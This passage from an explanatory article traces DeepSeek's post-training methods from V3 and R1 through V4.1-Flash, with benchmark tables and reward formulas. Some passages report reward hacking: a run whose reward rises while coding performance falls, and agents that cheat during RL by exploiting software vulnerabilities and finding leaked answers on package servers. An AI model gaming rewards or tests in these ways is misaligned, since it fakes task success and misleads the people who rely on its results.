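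DeepSeek had also changed its approach to rewards. Six months earlier, it had preferred a trained reward model to raw compiler feedback on LeetCode problems. For V3, it went back to compiler feedback on such problems and used rules to check some mathematics answers, because it considered rules hard to manipulate. It kept reward models for questions that rules could not check, and trained them on data that included the reasoning behind each score, to reduce reward hacking.

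V3 learned much of its reasoning from other models. For each area, such as code or mathematics, DeepSeek trained an expert model with SFT and RL, using answers from an internal version of R1. It then selected the experts' best answers as SFT data for V3. Reasoning RL therefore still came before preference training, but in separate models. In a test on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, data from these experts raised accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 74.6% to 83.2%. It also increased the average length of an answer from 769 to 1,510 tokens.

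### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek designed R1's training to keep the reasoning ability of R1-Zero, its experiment with RL alone, while making the model's output readable and the model more useful for general tasks. The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* describes this training in detail.

DeepSeek began training R1 with supervised fine-tuning of V3's pre-trained model on a small set of examples, a step it called a cold start. To make these examples, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.

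The next stage was RL on reasoning tasks, with GRPO and rule-based rewards. To discourage the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of target-language words in the reasoning.

DeepSeek then built a much larger SFT dataset. It sampled many answers from the model it had just trained and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them from V3's SFT data. It then fine-tuned V3's pre-trained model on this dataset instead of continuing to train the model from the first RL stage, so R1 learned from that model's answers but didn't inherit its parameters.

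In the second RL stage, the model still trained on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, and preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

| | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT before RL | More than a million examples | Thousands of examples of long reasoning |
| Rewards for reasoning | Trained reward models | Fixed rules |
| Between the RL stages | Nothing mentioned in second-hand accounts | SFT on about 800,000 examples, starting again from the pre-trained model |
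| Final RL stage | Preference rewards | Reasoning rewards, plus preference rewards in the last 400 steps |
| Rewards for preferences | Helpfulness, safety and rules | Helpfulness, safety, format and language |

Two of these changes help protect R1's reasoning from the preference training at the end. The second SFT dataset preserved the results of the reasoning stage as examples, which DeepSeek could use alongside general ones. The final stage also still included reasoning problems, so an update that harmed reasoning would lower the rewards on those problems, and later updates could correct it.

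R1's reasoning is also much longer. The mathematics examples in its second SFT dataset average about 6,100 tokens, roughly eight times as long as DeepSeek-V2.5's answers on MATH-500. Training on such long answers takes a lot of compute. R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours, on top of 101,000 for R1-Zero, while V3's SFT and RL together took 5,000.

### What each stage of R1's training changed

The table shows R1's scores after each step. They are percentages, except for the rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students. SimpleQA and C-SimpleQA contain short factual questions in English and Chinese, respectively. On AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo judges pairs of answers to open-ended prompts.

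| Benchmark | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| MMLU | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| C-Eval | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
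| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning RL raised the AIME score by 15 points. On tests of open-ended answers, the ArenaHard score fell by 3.8 points, but the AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7. Scores also rose on every knowledge test in the table, whereas DeepSeek-V2's scores on such tests fell slightly over its two RL stages.

One possible reason is that R1's reasoning prompts were more varied. They included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, while V2's reasoning stage covered only code and mathematics. Some of the improvement may also have been a recovery from the small first round of SFT. R1-Zero, which had no SFT, scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, so that round may have made the model worse at recalling facts or answering in the expected form.

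The largest gains from the final RL stage were in open-ended answers, with scores rising 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. Some of the ArenaHard gain may come from R1 learning that test's particular criteria, because DeepSeek used the benchmark's prompt format to collect judgements for training the helpfulness reward model. But people also liked R1's answers. On January 24, 2025, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

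The final stage didn't weaken reasoning overall, and its results don't show a general alignment tax. The AIME score rose by 1.7 points, about half a problem on a 30-problem test. DeepSeek describes the improvements in code and mathematics as marginal, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in the first RL stage. Among the knowledge tests, MMLU fell by 0.2 points and C-SimpleQA by 3.2, while C-Eval and SimpleQA each rose by more than 5.

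The scores in the table don't isolate the effect of preference training, though. The final stage included 1,300 steps of reasoning training before the preference rewards began, and the table has no scores at that point. Reasoning could have improved during those steps and then declined a little in the last 400.

DeepSeek did see such a decline when it trained with the helpfulness reward model. In a run that it gives as an example of reward hacking, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore limited RL with unreliable rewards to hundreds of steps.

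The reward for keeping to one language reduced performance less. DeepSeek tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

### Did R1's order come from DeepSeek-V2?

Some of what R1 shares with V2 can be traced through V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites V2 as a precedent for using GRPO, and R1 used the same algorithm. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1's preference training built on V3's data and methods.

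The evidence that R1's order came from V2 is weaker. DeepSeek explains R1's training process as a response to R1-Zero's faults, without mentioning V2's two stages. R1-Zero could already reason but wrote unclearly and did poorly on general tasks, so it made sense to work on preferences afterwards. DeepSeek could have chosen this order without V2's example.

Some influence is still likely, because the same people worked on several of these projects. Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, and Zhihong Shao, the lead author of the paper that introduced it, were both core contributors to R1 and would probably have known how the company had trained V2. But DeepSeek hadn't made the order a fixed practice, since V3, which came between the two models, mixed its prompts. V2 was a precedent for R1's order, but there is no clear evidence that it was the source.

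### From successive stages to specialist models

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, greatly expanded V3's use of expert models. DeepSeek trained a specialist for each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, and also covered writing and general questions. It trained each specialist with large-scale RL, then used it to generate training data for the final model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

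That further RL was a single stage covering reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences, as it had been for V3.2-Exp, an experimental version from September 2025. DeepSeek says the mixture balanced the model's abilities and avoided the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. This is plausible, because a loss of mathematical ability soon shows up in the rewards when every part of a run includes mathematics, but a later stage trained only on preferences has no such check. But DeepSeek's explanation includes no comparison with a staged run, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

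DeepSeek also changed GRPO's advantage formula. It still subtracted the group's mean reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so larger gaps between rewards produce larger advantages. With rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the best answer gets an advantage of 0.0075, compared with 0.75 for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The original formula gives 1.73 in both cases. The change suits a stage that mixes right-or-wrong rewards with graded judgements.

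For general tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with a generative one that writes an assessment using a rubric specific to each prompt. It also released an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which used only reasoning data in RL and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek had also relaxed the penalty on long answers, so the result doesn't show how much the model gained from leaving out preferences.

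In April 2026, DeepSeek dropped the mixed stage as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company still trained each specialist with SFT and GRPO, but then combined more than ten of them through on-policy distillation. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student model writes its own answer, and the teacher, one of the specialists, supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising:

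$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

In this formula, π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is specialist *i*, and *w_i* is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. *D*_KL is the same measure of difference that GRPO uses to penalise drift. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a specialist gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the student gives each 0.5, *D*_KL is about 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, *D*_KL falls to about 0.04.

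This gives the student much more detailed feedback than GRPO, which usually assigns one advantage to a whole answer. Like RL, it also trains the student on its own text, which probably helps limit forgetting. DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the losses that mixed RL often causes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes mixed RL more favourably, but both accounts could be right if mixing works better than successive stages and distillation works better still.

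V4's method serves the main purpose of V2's separate stages, since each specialist can train for as long as its subject needs, with its own rewards and settings. But the specialists can train in any order, because none starts from another's parameters. Instruction following is one specialist area alongside mathematics and coding, rather than a final stage for a model that has already learned both.

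DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that produce a single score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained judges its own answers using rubrics, and RL improves its judging at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust and needs little human annotation. But the model may overlook the same mistakes when judging an answer as it did when writing it.

DeepSeek kept the combination of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all the gains from this training to better and more varied tasks, and argues that work on data now helps more than new algorithms. The company kept its training procedure fixed, so this is good evidence for the value of better data but little evidence of how much the procedure matters.

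The same report shows that verifiable tasks don't prevent reward hacking. During RL, DeepSeek's agents often tried to cheat, for example by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or finding leaked answers on servers that host software packages. A rule that checks a mathematics answer is hard to exploit, but an agent that can run programs may be able to interfere with the test or find the solution elsewhere. DeepSeek responded by restricting what the agents could access.

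### Preference training in other models

Some developers outside DeepSeek still use the older order. For Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA followed SFT with RL on verifiable tasks, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. This resembles the sequences used for V2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate some of its SFT data, but *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) credits the general recipe to the company's earlier Nemotron 3 Nano.

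The Chinese company MiniMax may have taken a more mixed approach with its M2 models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training data for coding, office work, reasoning and general knowledge, along with a single RL system, Forge, for many kinds of agent. A single system makes it easier to train on all these tasks together, but MiniMax could also have used it to train on them one after another.
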